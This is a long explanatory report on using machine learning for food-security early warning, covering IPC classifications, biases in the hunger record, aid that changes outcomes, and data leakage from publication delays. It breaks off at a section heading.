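# Machine learning in agricultural and food-security early warning: what regular use requires beyond test accuracy

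## What agricultural early warning systems do and where machine learning enters

A food-security early warning system is an organisation that routinely collects data on rainfall, crops, prices and conflict, forecasts where harvests will fail or people will go hungry, and tells governments and aid agencies early enough for them to act. Governments and donors need this lead time because they have to budget for, buy and ship aid before it reaches households. A failed harvest can take several months to turn into hunger, so a good forecast can give them most of the time they need.

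An alliance of UN agencies, the European Union and several governments publishes a yearly count, the Global Report on Food Crises, of people facing high levels of acute food insecurity, meaning a shortage serious enough to call for urgent help. The 2026 edition put the number at 266 million people in 47 countries and territories in 2025, according to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026). That was almost 23% of the population analysed, nearly double the share in 2016. Dodd and Alterman's *AI and Global Food Security* gives a higher figure for 2024, nearly 300 million in 53 countries, but most of the drop is due to missing data. Eighteen countries and territories had no comparable figures for 2025, including Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and the Republic of Congo, which together accounted for more than 27 million people in 2024.

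Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues report in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* that the humanitarian sector still relies mainly on two sets of projections made by experts. They also report that academic researchers are publishing a growing number of alternatives based on machine learning, in which computer models learn a relationship from past examples and apply it to new cases.

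### From failed rain to hunger

FEWS NET, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, tracked how poor rains reduced Ethiopia's food supply through 2026. The country's main rains, the kiremt, fall from June to September and feed the meher harvest, which supplies over 85% of domestic cereals. *Peak lean season emerges as El Niño stalls kiremt rains* (FEWS NET, 2026) reports that by 20 June, rainfall deficits exceeded 100 millimetres in some areas, and central Tigray, Amhara and Oromia had their driest start to the season on record. Farmers in Tigray had planted less than half the usual area of long-cycle crops.

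Poor households there grow part of their food and buy the rest. In a typical year their own grain lasts until at least February. After a bad harvest it runs out sooner, and they go to market earlier, at the same time as their neighbours. Prices were already high. In the town of Sekota, maize and sorghum cost 23% and 26% more in May than in April, and more than double the five-year average. Income falls too, because farmers who plant less hire fewer people. For herders, poor pasture means thin animals, less milk and lower sale prices, so selling a goat buys less grain.

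Conflict affects each of these links. Fighting in northern Ethiopia disrupted markets, drove another 4,000 people into Sekota in May and kept labourers from reaching the sesame farms in the west, where many usually find work. Distant shocks act through prices. Diesel prices rose by about 40% between December 2025 and May 2026, which made grain more expensive to move even where supply was sufficient. Bharadwaj, King and Budimir (2025), in *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems*, call these knock-on effects cascading risks and argue that warning systems designed for one or two hazards handle them badly.

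Well before they starve, households sell firewood and livestock, borrow, migrate for work or dig for minerals. The food gap opens when the money from these no longer covers the cost of a basic diet. The same rainfall deficit can produce very different amounts of hunger, depending on stocks, prices, roads and what people have left to sell. A model that uses only rainfall will therefore miss much of what determines hunger.

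### The five phases and the 20% rule

To compare a drought in Ethiopia with a war in Sudan, agencies need a common scale. Most use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). The name covers both a five-phase scale of acute food insecurity and the multi-agency process that applies it. FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* sets out the phases:

| Phase | Name | What households face |
|---|---|---|
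| 1 | Minimal | They meet essential food and other needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | They have just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | They have food gaps, with high or above-usual acute malnutrition, or they fill the gaps only by using up essential assets or other crisis measures |
| 4 | Emergency | They have large food gaps, with very high acute malnutrition and excess deaths, or they limit the gaps only through emergency measures and the liquidation of assets |
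| 5 | Famine | They have an extreme lack of food even after every coping measure |

The phases describe households. An area receives a phase through the 20% rule: analysts assign it the worst phase for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. If $p_j$ is the share of the population in phase $j$, then

$$\text{area phase} = \max\Big\{k : \sum_{j=k}^{5} p_j \ge 0.20\Big\}$$

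A district of 100,000 people might have 40,000 in Phase 1, 39,000 in Phase 2, 15,000 in Phase 3 and 6,000 in Phase 4. The share in Phase 4 or worse is 6%, too few for the district to be classified as Emergency. The share in Phase 3 or worse is 21%, so the district is in Crisis, and its colour on the map would be the same if the 6,000 people in Phase 4 were in Phase 3. If 2,000 people moved from Phase 3 to Phase 2, the share in Phase 3 or worse would drop to 19% and the whole district would become Stressed. A small change in the number of people in each phase can therefore move the district's label by a full phase, and the labels also contain errors.

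In addition to the 20% rule, which here means that at least 20% of people have an extreme lack of food, a Famine classification requires acute malnutrition to reach 30% and deaths to reach 2 per 10,000 people per day. Analysts can also classify Famine "with reasonable evidence" when two of these three thresholds are clearly met and other evidence suggests that the third probably is. The term Famine applies only to areas, so a household in Phase 5 is classified as in "Catastrophe".

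West Africa and the Sahel use a related classification, the Cadre Harmonisé (CH). The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) records that the CH technical committee worked with the IPC partners to align tools and procedures as far as possible. International totals therefore usually combine the two as "IPC/CH Phase 3 or above". The 266 million is such a total, with equivalent figures from other sources added where necessary.

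### The main systems and what they issue

No single organisation covers the whole chain. Dodd and Alterman attribute this to trade-offs, as systems that cover a larger area or report more often tend to provide less detail or analytical depth.

| System | Operator | What it issues |
|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | US-funded network of analysts | Phase maps for the present and the next eight months, with monthly updates |
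| IPC | UN agencies, aid organisations, regional bodies and national governments | Phase maps and counts of people in each phase, for the present and usually one later period |
| Cadre Harmonisé | Governments and partners in West Africa and the Sahel | The same kind of analysis on a compatible scale |
| HungerMap LIVE | World Food Programme (WFP) | Frequent estimates of food consumption, with short-range forecasts in some countries |
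| GIEWS | UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Country monitoring of harvests, food supply and prices |
| ASAP | European Commission's Joint Research Centre | Alerts where crops or rangeland are doing unusually badly |

Some products draw on several of these. FAO and WFP issue a joint list of Hunger Hotspots twice a year. The latest, which the agencies announced on allAfrica (2026) on 27 November, names 16 places where they expect acute food insecurity to worsen significantly between December 2026 and May 2027, up from 13 in June. FEWS NET also uses its maps to estimate the number of people in need for aid budgets. *Food Assistance Outlook Brief June 2026* (2026) estimated that 115 to 125 million people would need urgent food assistance that December in the countries where FEWS NET has a presence. The Global Report's figure of 266 million covers different countries and a different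 period, so the difference doesn't show that the two sources disagree.

GIEWS and ASAP are crop monitors that cover fields or markets and leave households to other systems. Similar monitors include China's CropWatch, the US Department of Agriculture's foreign crop service and the EU's MARS yield forecasts. In *New review finds fundamental gaps and new opportunities*, MacNeil reports that when reviewers asked staff of such systems some years ago, nearly all named cropland maps, crop calendars (the usual planting and harvest dates) and weather data as their most important inputs. The worst gaps were in the calendars and in maps of which crop grows where. A forecaster who has the planting date wrong by a month will mistake a normal field for a failing one.

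### How FEWS NET and the IPC reach a classification

FEWS NET bases its projections on scenarios, which analysts build in the eight steps listed in *How We Make Projections*. They choose the area and period, classify the present situation, and write down assumptions about the months ahead. They trace how those assumptions would affect poor households' income and then their food. Next they classify the households, then the area, and finally they list events that could change the scenario. For Ethiopia in June 2026, the assumptions included below-average kiremt rain, above-average fertiliser prices and continued fighting in Amhara. Specialists supply some of the assumptions, and FEWS NET (2026) publishes a separate review of its rainfall and climate assumptions for seven regions.

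FEWS NET publishes full outlooks in February, June and October. Seyffer and colleagues count three to four a year over the longer record because it published quarterly until 2016. Each outlook has a map of current conditions, a near-term projection for about the first four months and a mid-term projection for months five to eight. Analysts publish shorter updates in the months between.

The IPC works by consensus. A working group of government staff, UN agencies and aid organisations, ideally hosted by the government, gathers household surveys, nutrition data, prices and climate forecasts. According to the Food Security Cluster's *Integrated Phase Classification*, a guide for country-level food aid coordinators, the group usually meets for a week-long workshop and agrees on a classification. An IPC support unit checks its quality, and the government validates it and then launches the results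 with FAO and WFP. Countries commonly repeat this every six months, and Seyffer and colleagues give two to three analyses a year as the norm.

An IPC analysis is slow, and the Food Security Cluster accepts that one is usually impossible in a sudden emergency. But the process produces agreement, and a ministry that has validated a figure is in a poor position to dispute it a month later. The partners can also revise one part of an analysis without redoing the rest. In September 2026 they found a risk of Famine among displaced people in Baidoa, Somalia. IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) describes how they updated the projection for that group alone in November. The national figure for October to December fell from 5.4 million to 5.3 million people, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026).

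FEWS NET belongs to the IPC partnership but calls its own maps "IPC-compatible", meaning that they use the same scale and key protocols but don't need the other partners' agreement. FEWS NET's projections can differ from the IPC's for the same place and months, so users cannot simply substitute one for the other. When FEWS NET went offline in early 2025, some users had to try replacing its projections with the IPC's.

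### Forecast date, lead time and nowcast

FEWS NET's later Ethiopia outlook illustrates these terms with actual dates. In June, its analysts had expected much of the northeast to improve to Stressed from October, when the harvest came in, with Crisis persisting along the Tekeze River. They had also listed risks to this forecast, including worse rain than forecast and an escalation of the fighting, both of which occurred. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), the new outlook came out on 10 November, used information available up to 30 October, and projected Emergency from February 2027 in the areas worst hit by drought.

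The forecast date is the day an organisation issues a forecast, here 10 November. The lead time is the interval between that day and the period the forecast describes, here about twelve weeks to the start of February and nearly six months to the start of May. The evidence was eleven days old at publication, so a measure of how far ahead the analysts were predicting should start from 30 October.

A nowcast is an estimate of present conditions made before anyone has measured them directly. For example, a model might use October's rainfall and prices to estimate how many Ethiopian households are short of food that month, before an October survey is available. A nowcast is easier to make than a forecast because its lead time is zero, but it can still be very useful where surveys happen once a year or never.

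### Where machine learning enters

Machine learning models are used at four points in the chain. At the first, they turn satellite images into data about crops and rain. People mark which pixels in a sample of past images were maize, bare soil or flood water. A model learns how each looks through the season and then labels all the other pixels. Dodd and Alterman describe a system from NASA Harvest, the US space agency's food-security programme, that uses a single model to map cropland and detect floods. Weather models such as Google's NeuralGCM are used in a related way to forecast long-range rainfall.

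Image data can fail in ways that a test on labelled images would not reveal. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes FEWS NET's attempt to track East African herds by satellite. The satellites passed at noon, when cattle shelter under trees, so the images showed no cattle.

Machine learning also fills gaps in survey data. A model can learn from districts with household surveys how food consumption relates to data available everywhere, such as rainfall, market prices and reported violence, and then estimate consumption in districts without surveys. The World Bank's ZeroHungerAI uses large language models to turn local news articles into frequent indicators of food insecurity. These methods are appealing because 18 countries are missing from the latest global count. However, places without surveys are often at war, and a relationship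 learned in peaceful districts may not hold there.

Yield forecasting is the third use. A model relates past harvests to the weather and crop greenness in those seasons, then estimates this year's yield before harvest. Official yield records are often short, and the forecast has to be updated as the season's data arrive.

The most ambitious use of machine learning is to forecast hunger itself. Seyffer and colleagues describe two models that do this. One, by Lentz and colleagues (2019), predicts food crises from detailed public data, in some cases more accurately than the consensus process. The other, by Busker and colleagues (2024), forecasts IPC phases up to twelve months ahead and performs comparably to FEWS NET in pastoral and agro-pastoral areas. Other models forecast related measures. HungerMap LIVE has piloted 60-day forecasts of food consumption in four countries. In Kenya, the University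 of California, Berkeley, and the National Drought Management Authority developed a tool that forecasts acute malnutrition within the government's early warning dashboard.

An analyst who receives a yield estimate or a rainfall map can check it against other evidence, such as a phone call from the district. A model that forecasts the IPC phase produces what the analyst would otherwise produce, and if the forecast is wrong, someone has to explain why to a minister or a donor. Button, FEWS NET's communications lead, stresses that FEWS NET can explain its assumptions and has spent forty years earning the trust of the governments that supply its data, and that neither is true of a new model. One would expect FEWS NET's staff to argue this, but I think the point holds. It supports making a person responsible for a model's forecast, though it does not show that the analyst's forecast is more accurate.

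Accuracy on past data is only part of what a working system needs. A test score measures how closely a model matched known outcomes in a dataset that researchers assembled and cleaned afterwards. An early warning system has to produce its forecast on a fixed day from whatever data has arrived, and somebody has to take responsibility for that forecast and release money or food based on it. FEWS NET published its November 2026 outlook for Ethiopia with incomplete food aid data. It reported that about 700,000 people had received food aid in September, 73% fewer than in August, but warned that the true number might be higher because figures from one large distribution programme had not arrived by the end of October. A model that relied on those figures would have had to guess the missing ones, do without the aid data or treat the fall as real, and a test on the completed archive would not have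 shown which it did.

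## Choosing what to forecast and which record to treat as the truth

A forecasting model needs a target, the quantity it predicts, and a record of that quantity's past values to learn from. The same record is later used to check the model's forecasts, so an error in it harms both training and testing. Usable records are hard to find. *Potential and limitations of machine learning modeling for forecasting Acute Food Insecurity* (2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found them scattered across sources, with uneven coverage. The choice of target and record should start from the decision the forecast is meant to inform, rather than from whichever record is easiest to download.

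### Four possible targets

| Target | Decision it serves | Who measures it, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Crop yield | How much grain to import or release from reserves | Agriculture ministries and statistics offices, after each harvest |
| IPC phase | How to divide food aid between countries and districts | IPC working groups two to four times a year; FEWS NET three times a year, with updates between |
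| Share of households with poor food consumption | Where to expand or cut food and cash programmes at short notice | WFP and its partners through household surveys, monthly or better in some countries and rarely in others |
| Child wasting | Where to send treatment supplies and nutrition staff | Survey teams occasionally, clinics continuously, and fixed monitoring sites monthly in a few countries |

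A yield forecast can reach a finance ministry in time to order grain. It predicts how much food the fields will produce, but not who can afford to buy it. Official yield statistics are also sparse in many of the countries that most need the forecast.

The IPC phase is the forecast target most closely tied to aid spending, because IPC figures guide about six billion dollars of aid a year. FEWS NET's phases are also convenient for modellers. The network publishes the map data behind each outlook, and researchers have trained models on these data since at least 2019, according to *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024). But a phase is a committee's or an analyst's judgement about a whole area, not a direct measurement.

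Data on food consumption come from household surveys. The Food Consumption Score, for example, weights the number of days in the past week on which a household ate each type of food. The reduced Coping Strategies Index, also common, counts the days on which a household had to cope by measures such as eating less or borrowing food. Both can change within weeks, which suits a programme manager who has to move supplies quickly. They also measure different aspects of hunger, so the same household can look badly off on one and fine on the other. Even the headline global measures often differ on which countries are worst off and whether hunger is rising, according to the Food Security Portal, a project of the International Food Policy Research Institute.

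Wasting, also called acute malnutrition, means that a child is dangerously thin. It is the last of the four targets to appear, after the food gap has affected children's bodies. Both hunger and disease cause it. Survey teams weigh and measure children, at a cost of $10,000 to $40,000 per survey, according to *Predicting the burden of acute malnutrition in drought-prone regions of Kenya* (Checchi, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2026). Clinic records cost less because health workers already keep them, and Tadesse, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) used them to forecast wasting by sub-county in *Forecasting acute childhood malnutrition in Kenya using machine learning*. But the records cover only children whose families reach a clinic, and a drought or war can change which families do.

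### Errors in the IPC record

IPC working groups often receive survey indicators that point to different phases for the same place. They settle on a phase in closed discussions, and many donors suspect them of inflating the numbers to attract funding. In 2021 the IPC asked a group of researchers to evaluate its work. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Food*) reports the main result. The researchers repeatedly heard the worry about inflation in interviews with 21 people who worked with the IPC or used its figures. But when they examined 9,394 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people, they found that the IPC had undercounted people in acute hunger.

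Their test uses the 20% line. Most working groups round the share of people in Phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5%, so areas fall into bins at 10%, 15%, 20% and so on. Over thousands of areas, the number in each bin should change smoothly, because actual hunger levels have no natural break at 20%. The researchers left out the bins near the line, fitted a smooth curve to the others and used it to estimate how many areas each bin should have held. The 15% bin held 46% more areas than expected. The 20% bin held 3% fewer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the 25% and 30% bins held 15% and 19% fewer. The surplus at 15% roughly equals the combined shortfall in the three bins above it. Groups trying to attract more money would have produced a surplus just above the line, so the surplus at 15% looks like a result of caution.

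The pile-up can be turned into a number of people. If $\bar N$ is the average population of an area in the 15% bin, about 380,000, and $m_b$ is the number of areas missing from bin $b$, then the undercount near the line is

$$U = \bar N \sum_{b \in \{20,25,30\}} m_b \cdot \frac{b-15}{100}$$

Recording 15% for an area that should be at 25% removes 10% of 380,000, or 38,000 people, from the count. These omissions total about 16.3 million people over the seven years of assessments.

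The study's best-known figure, that the IPC misses about one in five hungry people, comes from a separate comparison. For 1,849 of the assessments, in 15 countries, the researchers had the survey indicators the working groups had seen. Each indicator implies a share of people in Phase 3 or worse. Averaging those shares put 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the 226.9 million the groups had reported. The gap of 66.2 million is 23% of the larger figure. Michelson and colleagues estimate that the pile-up at the line explains only about 6.5% of this gap.

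The reliability of the one-in-five figure depends on whether a plain average of indicators is a fair substitute for the truth. The IPC trains its analysts not to average, because local knowledge can show that an indicator is misleading. Eating wild foods, for instance, is ordinary in some places and a sign of desperation in others. The gap remained when the researchers dropped each indicator in turn, which answers part of the objection. But if they count everyone whom the worst indicator places in Phase 3, the total rises to 488 million, so the size of the undercount depends heavily on the measure used. The evidence that the IPC undercounts rather than overcounts is much stronger, because the pile-up at 15% doesn't rely on averaging and appears in countries with very different levels of hunger.

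Their claim that 46% of locations now in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse goes too far. The 15% bin holds 46% more areas than expected, which means that 46 of every 146 areas in it, or about 32%, are misplaced. The calculation doesn't apply to areas at 5% or 10%.

Groups undercounted more where the indicators disagreed more. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, co-author Kathy Baylis suggests that committees fear being accused of exaggerating, so "when in doubt, they undercount". Her explanation fits the data, although nobody outside the meetings can check it. Groups might also lower their figures because they expect aid to arrive. The researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where they found a weak link that they could not rule out. They found no undercounting for Phase 4 or worse.

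### What a model learns near the 20% line

Suppose 1,000 districts look identical to a model, with the same rain, prices and conflict, and 560 of them are truly in Crisis. Suppose also that working groups classify 15% of those 560 (84 districts) as Stressed, in line with the shortfall in the 25% bin. The record then has 476 districts in Crisis and 524 Stressed. A model trained on it learns that such a district has a 47.6% chance of Crisis. If it forecasts Crisis only when the chance is above 50%, it will forecast Stressed for all 1,000.

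| Forecast for all 1,000 districts | Correct according to the record | Correct in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 524 | 440 |
| Crisis | 476 | 560 |

The test uses the same record, so the worse forecast scores better. If the true chance of Crisis is $p$ and groups miss a fraction $m$ of the real cases, the model learns to predict a probability of $p(1-m)$. With $m = 0.15$, a model that forecasts Crisis at 50% or above won't do so until the true chance reaches $0.5/0.85$, or 59%. If the true chance is 56%, more data of the same kind only brings the model's estimate closer to 47.6%.

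Lowering the cut-off to 42.5% would repair the forecast if $m$ were known and constant, but $m$ is unknown, and the undercount varies between countries and grows where the indicators conflict. Nobody can tell which individual districts have the wrong label. One partial remedy is to forecast the share of people in Phase 3 or worse, so that a district at 19% is no longer treated as completely different from one at 20%, although the shares themselves tend to be too low. Another is to report scores separately for districts recorded between 15% and 25%. A comparison with the raw survey indicators would be better, but the countries own that data, and Michelson and colleagues did not have permission to publish it.

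The bias is harmless to a budget officer who wants to know what the IPC will announce because money follows the announcement, but a model that copies the committees' caution is a poor guide for an agency looking for hungry people. FEWS NET's labels raise a similar question. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* compares the network's projections with the network's next assessment, so high agreement means that the analysts' forecasts match their later judgement. The *Nature Food* study covered neither FEWS NET nor the Cadre Harmonisé, so it is unknown whether they also undercount near the line.

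### When aid prevents the crisis that the forecast described

If a model forecasts Crisis in March, donors send food in May, and surveyors find the district only Stressed in July, the forecast goes on record as a false alarm, even if the food prevented a crisis. Michelson told the University of Illinois that if such analyses are correct, "they are in a sense always wrong".

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a prediction as performative when making it can change the outcome. Food crisis warnings fit a type described in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), in which the forecast is meant to prompt an action that makes it untrue. This makes ordinary test scores hard to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) points out that a model that separates high-risk from low-risk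 cases less well after its launch may be doing good.

The effect on training is easiest to follow with numbers. Let $r_0$ be a district's chance of Crisis without aid, $r_1$ its chance with aid, and $q$ the chance that aid arrives. If the record doesn't show who received aid, a model learns the mixture

$$r = (1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1$$

With $r_0 = 0.8$, $r_1 = 0.3$ and $q = 0.6$, the model learns a probability of 0.50. If donors then cut their budgets and $q$ falls to 0.3, the true probability rises to 0.65, but the model still predicts 0.50. A model trained when aid was plentiful therefore underestimates the risk when aid is scarce, and aid budgets are now shrinking. Conversely, a model trained when aid was scarce will raise false alarms when aid increases.

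Retraining can make this problem worse. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model produced more false positives after it was retrained on outcomes its own predictions had influenced. In food security, retraining would probably lead to more missed crises instead. When a warning brings aid that prevents a crisis, the record shows a drought with no crisis. A model retrained on that record could stop issuing warnings during droughts, and the aid could then stop as well.

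The most direct remedy is to forecast need without aid. FEWS NET already does this for its population figures. According to its June 2026 brief, these count everyone in Phase 3 (Crisis) or worse, plus people in lower phases who would probably be in Crisis without food assistance. Its area phases, by contrast, describe conditions after planned and likely aid. An exclamation mark flags areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without that aid, such as Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma refugee camps, which FEWS NET projects will be in "Crisis!" in December 2026. A modeller who downloads the phases but drops the exclamation marks loses the main indication of where aid changed the label. Need without aid must itself be estimated, because no survey can observe it.

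Modellers can also include aid in the forecast. They then need a log of how much arrived, where and when, and must state what deliveries each forecast assumes. One of FEWS NET's June 2026 projections, for example, explicitly assumes that aid will cover 50% to 75% of needs for at least a quarter of the population. Estimating the effect of aid requires comparable districts with and without it, which are rare because agencies send aid where conditions are worst. If the data omit the reasons for sending it, the estimates may even wrongly imply that aid causes hunger. Dedicated studies can help measure the effect. HAEC's *Evaluation in Action* (2024), from a programme that evaluates emergency aid, describes a study of the effects of delayed food assistance among 724 households in Niger.

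When a forecast food crisis doesn't happen, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether the forecast was wrong or aid prevented the crisis. Nobody can observe the same district in the same season with and without food aid, and no agency should withhold food to test a forecast. Forecasters could therefore explain any false alarm as a crisis averted. A fair rule is to accept that explanation only where delivery records show that enough aid arrived in time. Estimates of the gap between hunger needs and funding in 2023 ranged from 33% to 53%, so in many places aid will have fallen short and the outcome can still be used to test the forecast. Harvests offer another check, because food aid delivered after a drought can't change the yield of the crop that failed.

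### What measuring the outcome every month adds

Most hunger records are too infrequent to show a crisis developing. Kenya and Malawi have tried sentinel sites, fixed places where staff ask the same questions or take the same measurements every month.

Catholic Relief Services started a monthly household survey in southern Malawi in 2016, after floods had displaced about 230,000 people the year before. Each questionnaire took under ten minutes. The organisation later worked with Microsoft to train models on 1,886 households that had answered for at least 20 months in a row, to predict which would exceed a set score on the reduced Coping Strategies Index. The best model was right for 83% of households one month ahead, while always predicting "no" would have been right for 55% to 63%, depending on the cut-off. Its accuracy was still about 79% four months ahead. The household's past scores and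 20 other questions, out of 126 variables, were enough, and performance was decent once the model had 15 months of history, which covers a full seasonal cycle. Location was among the strongest predictors, so the model would need retraining for each new area. More than a third of the households were above the cut-off, which made the task much easier than finding rare emergencies.

Kenya's record is far longer. Every month, National Drought Management Authority staff measure the upper arms of children under five at sites in 23 dry counties. A circumference below 125 millimetres counts as wasting. *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition* (Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts 3.6 million of these measurements, from 2006 to 2020, into monthly wasting rates for wards, the smallest administrative unit in the study. It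 excludes rates based on fewer than 50 children. A ward is in alert if more than 15% of its children are wasted, which was true of only 371 of 21,272 monthly ward records, under 2%.

The researchers trained each model on 36 months of data, forecast up to 12 months ahead, then moved the window forward and repeated the process. They compared models that used outside data such as rainfall, plant growth, food prices and conflict, models that used only the ward's wasting rate in the three latest months, and hybrid models that used both. The table gives average results at one, three and six months ahead.

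| Inputs | Share of alerts the model caught | Share of the model's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data only | 39%, 29%, 19% | 41%, 32%, 19% |
| Past wasting only | 48%, 33%, 20% | 54%, 38%, 23% |
| Hybrid | 53%, 40%, 33% | 51%, 32%, 18% |

Adding recent wasting measurements to the outside data helped most at short range. It raised the share of variation in wasting that the model explained from 39% to 53% one month ahead, but only from 19% to 23% six months ahead. Frequent measurement probably also helped the model that used only outside data, because its training examples were recent and monthly. Earlier models trained on occasional national surveys had explained only 8% to 11% of the variation, even when estimating present conditions, though in other settings. The outside data helped predict alerts further ahead. Forecasts from past wasting alone looked like the old curve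 shifted forward in time, so they are better at tracking a crisis already under way than at predicting a new one.

The paper's description of its six-month forecasts as reasonably accurate is generous. Averaged over the whole period, the hybrid model missed two thirds of alerts six months ahead, and more than four in five of its alarms were wrong. Constenla-Villoslada and colleagues propose that a useful model should catch 60% of alerts, be right in 60% of its alarms, and beat the model that uses only past wasting. They divided the record into four periods. One month ahead, the hybrid reached 60% on both measures in the first and last periods. Three months ahead, it came closest in 2006–2009, when it caught 68% of alerts and 59% of its alarms were right. Six months ahead, it did not reach 60% on both measures in any period.

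In 2016 the Authority reselected its monitoring sites and kept only half of the original wards. The models took two years to recover, and during that time their six-month forecasts caught no alerts. A severe drought began in the same months, so the failure came when families most needed a warning. The new sites may have produced unreliable data at first. The researchers also suggest that aid was responsible, because food and cash deliveries in 2016–2017 far exceeded those in the 2011 drought and their dataset contained no aid figures. That would be a real example of the aid problem, but nobody can separate the two explanations without delivery records.

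Even with monthly measurements, a team has to choose how to measure wasting. Checchi and colleagues used surveys from northern Kenya in 2015–2019 that define wasting by weight for height or by swelling. Wasting was 15% or more in 45 of the 67 survey areas on which they tested their best model. The monthly arm measurements, which cover a wider set of dry counties, put only about two wards a month above 15% between mid-2016 and mid-2018. Some of the difference may arise because the surveys and the sites cover different places and dates, but a 15% alert line clearly means something different under each method, so a team that switches from one record to the other has to reset its threshold.

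### Questions to settle before any modelling

- **Who will decide what on the basis of this forecast, and by when?** A ministry ordering grain and a nutrition team placing clinic staff need different targets, areas and lead times.
- **Is the aim to predict hunger or to predict the official classification?** Either can be useful, but the model's users should know which one they are getting.
- **Who measures the outcome, and will they still be doing so in two years?** Countries do drop out of monitoring, and a change of sites can be nearly as damaging.
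- **How many bad cases does the record contain, and from how many separate crises?** The surveys that Checchi and colleagues used covered a single drought, which leaves little basis for judging how a model would handle the next one.
- **Which way does the record err, and is there an independent measurement to check it against?** Clinic admissions or raw survey answers can serve, if their owners will share them.
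- **Does the target describe conditions with aid or without it?** Someone has to log deliveries by place and date from the start, because reconstructing them later is difficult.
- **How will a warning count if aid followed it?** The team should write this rule down before it issues the first forecast, while nobody yet has a result to defend.

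## Using only the data that existed on the forecast date

After choosing a target, a team has to find out which data will exist on the day it issues the forecast. Satellite rainfall estimates arrive within days, but a battle may take weeks to enter a database, and a country's economic growth figure can take two years. This delay between an event and the day data about it can be used is called data latency.

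A test on past data hides delays in publishing data, because researchers usually download each series long afterwards, when it is complete. A row labelled June 2019 then includes data about that month that were published later, so a model that forecasts September 2019 from that row uses information nobody had in June. Using information in training or testing that would not have been available on the forecast date is called leakage. It makes the test score too high, and the team discovers the model's lower accuracy only after the model goes into use.

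Let $x_t^{(v)}$ be the value for period $t$ in the version that its producer published on day $v$. A forecast issued on day $d$ can use only

$$x_t^{(v)} \quad \text{with} \quad v \le d$$

while a careless test uses $x_t^{(D)}$, where $D$ is the day of the download. The two can differ for three reasons. The producer may have published nothing for period $t$ by day $d$. It may have published a value and revised it later. Or the value may have been missing on day $d$, and someone filled the gap afterwards. Shifting the dates corrects for late publication. Revised values and filled gaps are harder to deal with, because the modeller needs a copy of the data as they stood at the time.

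### Figures that nobody has published yet

GDP is usually the input with the longest publication delay. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) note that a year's growth figure is often unavailable until one or two years later. A forecast issued in June 2026 should therefore use 2024 growth. That figure helps a model tell poorer countries from richer ones, but it can't reveal a recession that began in spring 2026.

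Each country publishes crop yields after its own harvest, so the modeller has to ask the ministry when each past figure came out and whether it changed later. Yearly labels make it easy to include data that did not exist on the forecast date. For example, if someone joins "2026 yield" to a row for Ethiopia in June 2026, the row contains a harvest that farmers will not bring in until October.

Hunger classifications can also give a test information too early, though this is less obvious. FEWS NET publishes full outlooks four months apart, while IPC and Cadre Harmonisé analyses appear in most months but for different countries each time, as Machefer and colleagues describe. Classifications are also dated earlier than they are published. For example, the outlook for Ethiopia that FEWS NET published on 10 November used information only up to the end of October. In a dataset with one row per district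 per month, its classification of current conditions would go in the October row. A test that starts from the end of October and uses that row gets the map ten days too early. Those ten days matter because the previous full outlook dates from June, so a valid test has to rely on a classification four months older, plus any changes from the shorter monthly updates.

### Rainfall and weather data that change after publication

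CHIRPS, a rainfall dataset that many food-security models use, combines satellite measurements of cold cloud tops with rain gauge readings. The Climate Hazards Center, the Californian group that produces it, describes two releases on its *CHIRPS v3* page. A preliminary version appears two days after each five-day period ends, on the 2nd, 7th, 12th, 17th, 22nd and 27th of the month. The final version for each month typically follows in the third week of the next month.

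The two versions differ mainly in which gauge readings they include. According to the US Geological Survey's *CHIRPS 3.0*, the preliminary version includes only station readings that arrive within a day, while other stations take up to about 20 days after the end of the month to report in full. The revision is therefore likely to be largest where gauges exist but report slowly. The stations behind the preliminary data also change over the years. The Climate Hazards Center recently added more than 38,000 station records from a US government database to its own, and new readings from them go into the preliminary version first. A preliminary estimate from 2026 may therefore be better than one from 2016, even for the same district.

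ERA5 is a weather reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) releases a preliminary version about five days behind real time and a final one after two to three months. The two are usually the same, but when they differ, the difference can matter. The final data for 1 September to 13 December 2021, a period that covers the main part of East Africa's short rains, differed from the preliminary data, including in soil moisture, which crop models often use. EMD's *Important* (2024), a notice from a wind-energy software company, reports a second difference, from July to October 2024, after unrepresentative snow measurements in the Alps led ECMWF to rerun the model. EMD found that monthly average wind speeds typically changed by less than 0.1 metres per second, while speeds at single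 moments changed by up to 10 metres per second. That revision would have little effect on a model that uses monthly averages.

Researchers can no longer get the 2021 ERA5 data as forecasters saw them, because ECMWF routinely overwrites the preliminary version with the final one about two months after the month in question. CEDA, a British archive, keeps a separate copy of the preliminary data, but only for the latest six months (*ECMWF ERA5t*).

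### Why the newest vegetation value is the least certain

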